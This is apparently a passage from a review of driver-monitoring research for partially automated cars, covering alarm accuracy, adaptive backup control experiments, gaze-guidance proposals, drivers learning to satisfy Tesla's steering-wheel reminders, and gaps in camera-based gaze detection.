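On these figures, the program whose alarms were correct 1.8% of the time could justify a quiet reminder at most. Even that is doubtful, because needless reminders do more harm as they accumulate. After 18 of them in an hour, a driver may ignore the next one or switch the system off.

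Stopping the car requires the strongest evidence because a stopped car is a hazard, as it was in both fatal Ford crashes. A system can reduce this risk by escalating in stages and stopping the car only after the driver has ignored several warnings. Each ignored warning is further evidence that the driver is asleep or incapacitated.

### Handing control to the car, or back to the driver

Level 2 cars often respond to an inattentive driver by switching the automation off. This discourages misuse, but it gives the steering to someone who has just shown that he isn't watching. The opposite approach is to let people drive and have the automation step in when they look away.

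Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, compared two responses to a driver looking away. Thirty-one people drove a desktop simulator at a constant 70 km/h and had to change a CD six times per drive. In one condition, they steered until they had looked away from the screen for 1.5 seconds, and then the car took over. In another, the car steered until they had looked away for that long, and then they had to steer. In a third, they steered throughout.

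With automatic backup, people stayed closer to the lane centre than when they steered throughout, and they reported the lowest workload. When the car instead forced them to steer while distracted, their largest departures from the lane centre were greater than with backup, and they liked the system less. However, the road had no traffic or obstacles, and the automation kept to the lane centre by design. Backup was therefore almost certain to improve lane-keeping, and the experiment couldn't show what happens when the backup makes a mistake.

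A larger experiment did include such mistakes. In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (2020), Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues assigned 91 students to seven groups and excluded two of them from the analysis. Each student drove a simulator for less than three minutes while doing a memory task on a laptop. The automation failed to avoid a fallen tree that blocked the road after about a minute and a stalled motorcycle after about two. The students had roughly 5 seconds to respond to the tree and 2 to the motorcycle.

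Two groups of students supervised continuous automation. In the group with their hands off the wheel, 10 of 13 did nothing about the tree, compared with 2 of 13 in the group that had to keep a hand on the wheel. Two students in each group did nothing about the motorcycle. The tree result, unlike the result from Volvo's test track, suggests that keeping a hand on the wheel helps, but the difference between the groups disappeared once the students had experienced a failure.

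Four other groups drove themselves with backup. For two of them, the car took over whenever it judged that the driver was distracted. For the other two, it took over only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something. The last group drove without automation. The published counts give these results:

| | Encounters with an obstacle | Collisions | Share of the drive under automatic control |
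|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 24 | 0 | 0% |
| Backup triggered by gaze alone | 52 | 12 (23%) | 56% |
| Backup triggered by gaze and road | 50 | 33 (66%) | 17% |

Cabrall and colleagues conclude that adding information about the road reduced needless automatic control without making driving less safe. Students who could see when the backup was active rated it 6.3 out of 10 with the road information and 3.9 without it. The safety conclusion is based on time spent off the road and the students' own ratings, but the collisions suggest that driving became less safe.

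The researchers attribute most of the 45 collisions to the experimental system rather than to complacent drivers. In 19, the student was trying to avoid the obstacle but couldn't get control back from the automation. Another 18 followed malfunctions, such as the automation keeping control from an attentive driver. Only three students with backup didn't notice an obstacle or didn't try to avoid it, a rate of 3%, compared with 31% under continuous automation. However, the 3% comes from an experimenter's observations and the 31% from steering and brake records, so the two aren't directly comparable.

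A programming error doubled the time limits for gaze, so a student had to look at the screen for 4 seconds, instead of the intended 2, to regain control. The motorcycle appeared about 2 seconds ahead, so even a student who looked up immediately could be locked out until after the collision. A backup system should therefore let the driver override it at once by braking or steering.

Having the car take over helps only when it can handle something the driver has missed. If neither has detected an obstacle, transferring control achieves nothing, and if only the driver has detected it, taking control away can cause a crash. Before taking over, the system would need to estimate how likely the car is to be wrong as well as how likely the driver is to be inattentive.

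### Guiding the eyes to a hazard

A gentler option is to show the driver where to look. *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting* (Shleibik, Sinclair and Haring, 2025) proposes a system for when an automated car can't identify an object and asks the driver to take over. A camera finds where the driver is looking. Software then picks out other parts of the scene that are relevant to the decision, such as a car in the next lane, and plots a path through them to the unidentified object. Markers on the windscreen guide the driver's eyes along this path, while sounds indicate how urgent the situation is.

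The route through other road users is meant to stop drivers from fixating on the hazard and overlooking a way round it, but each stop takes time. If a driver needs 0.4 seconds to shift their gaze to a marker and take in what is there, two stops on the way to the pedestrian would take 0.8 of the 1.1 seconds available in the running example. The system might have to use the route only when there are several seconds to spare.

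Shleibik and colleagues haven't yet built a prototype of guided gaze or tested it on drivers. It wouldn't help with silent failures, because the car has to know where the hazard is, and it would do little for drivers who see the obstacle but expect the car to avoid it. A useful test would compare guided gaze with a single arrow pointing at the hazard, and measure when drivers brake as well as where they look.

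### Learning to satisfy the monitor

Once a predictor triggers something unpleasant, people have a reason to avoid setting it off. They can do so by supervising properly or by learning how little they can do without setting it off.

The best evidence comes from a monitor that measured steering force instead of gaze. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who had never used Level 2 automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. If the steering wheel detected no force for a while, Autopilot displayed a reminder. If the driver didn't respond, it added sounds and eventually slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

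The drivers travelled 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders. From the first week to the fourth, the number of reminders per mile that ended at the first stage rose 26%, while the number that escalated fell 64%. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last, although one driver accounted for 12 of the 16. An engineer who counted only the escalated reminders would conclude that supervision had improved.

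Around the first-stage reminders, however, the share of time drivers spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points from the first week to the fourth. The share they spent looking away from the road, excluding looks at the car's display, rose by 9 points. They also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended. They seem to have learned how long they could do other things before the warnings became a nuisance.

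The monitor's errors may have encouraged this. In 52% of the first-stage cases the researchers could judge, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't applying enough force. These drivers could learn only to nudge the wheel when reminded, and some used a knee. Drivers also spent a smaller share of their time looking at the road while a reminder was showing, probably because it appeared on the central screen.

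David Harkey, president of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, makes a similar point in the institute's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. He says people will nudge the wheel if a system teaches them that this counts as paying attention. A gaze monitor is harder to satisfy without looking at the road, but if a brief glance resets its timer, it can teach drivers to glance ahead without paying attention. In the San Antonio crash, according to the NTSB, Ford's system warned the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact, and he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. His brief looks ahead then prevented another warning, but nobody knows whether he had learned to do this.

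Drivers also change their behavior for reasons other than the monitor. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* followed 29 people who used Volvo's Pilot Assist for four weeks. In two of the three groups, the odds of distraction or hands-free driving with the system on were higher in the last two weeks than in the first two. The third group did these things often from the start. Growing trust in the automation could explain the increase just as well as growing knowledge of the reminders, and the Tesla study had no comparison group to separate the two explanations.

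A good predictor can also become less accurate as drivers adapt to the system. Slow responses to reminders helped to identify drivers who crashed after half an hour on Volvo's track. In the Tesla study, first-stage reminders were about 0.4 seconds shorter by the fourth week, though drivers were supervising no better. If owners learn to respond faster out of habit, a limit of 0.9 seconds will miss some of the drivers it was meant to identify.

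A carmaker should therefore repeat its tests after people have used the system for weeks, and judge the system together with the behaviour it produces. Bärgman and Victor (2019) make this case for driver assistance in general, rerunning real rear-end crashes in simulation to estimate the combined effect of an assistance system and the change it causes in where drivers look. A warning that prevents some crashes could still do harm overall if drivers who rely on it look away more.

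### Drivers the camera can't read

Reported error rates usually describe people whose eyes the camera could see. In the Tesla study, human coders judged gaze from video, and darkness and dark sunglasses often defeated them. The gaps were most common in the most serious cases:

| Reminder sequence | Cases | Gaze data missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ended at the first stage | 3,786 | 32% |
| Escalated | 72 | 58% |
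| Ended in a lockout | 16 | 69% |

Suppose a program detects 90% of lapses when it has gaze data and none when it doesn't. If gaze data were missing as often as in the escalated cases, the program would detect about 38% of lapses. Treating missing data as looking away, as the CD-changing experiment did, would avoid those misses but produce false alarms for attentive drivers in sunglasses. A fair report includes cases with missing gaze data and gives separate error rates for day and night and for people with and without glasses.

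People also differ in how they normally look around, so a single threshold will flag some careful drivers and miss some careless ones. A system could compare each driver with his own past behaviour, but a driver who has never supervised properly would then look normal. People who refuse to be filmed aren't in the test data, so the published error rates won't apply to them if they behave differently from volunteers. If an owner covers the camera for privacy, the system can't detect lapses from his gaze.
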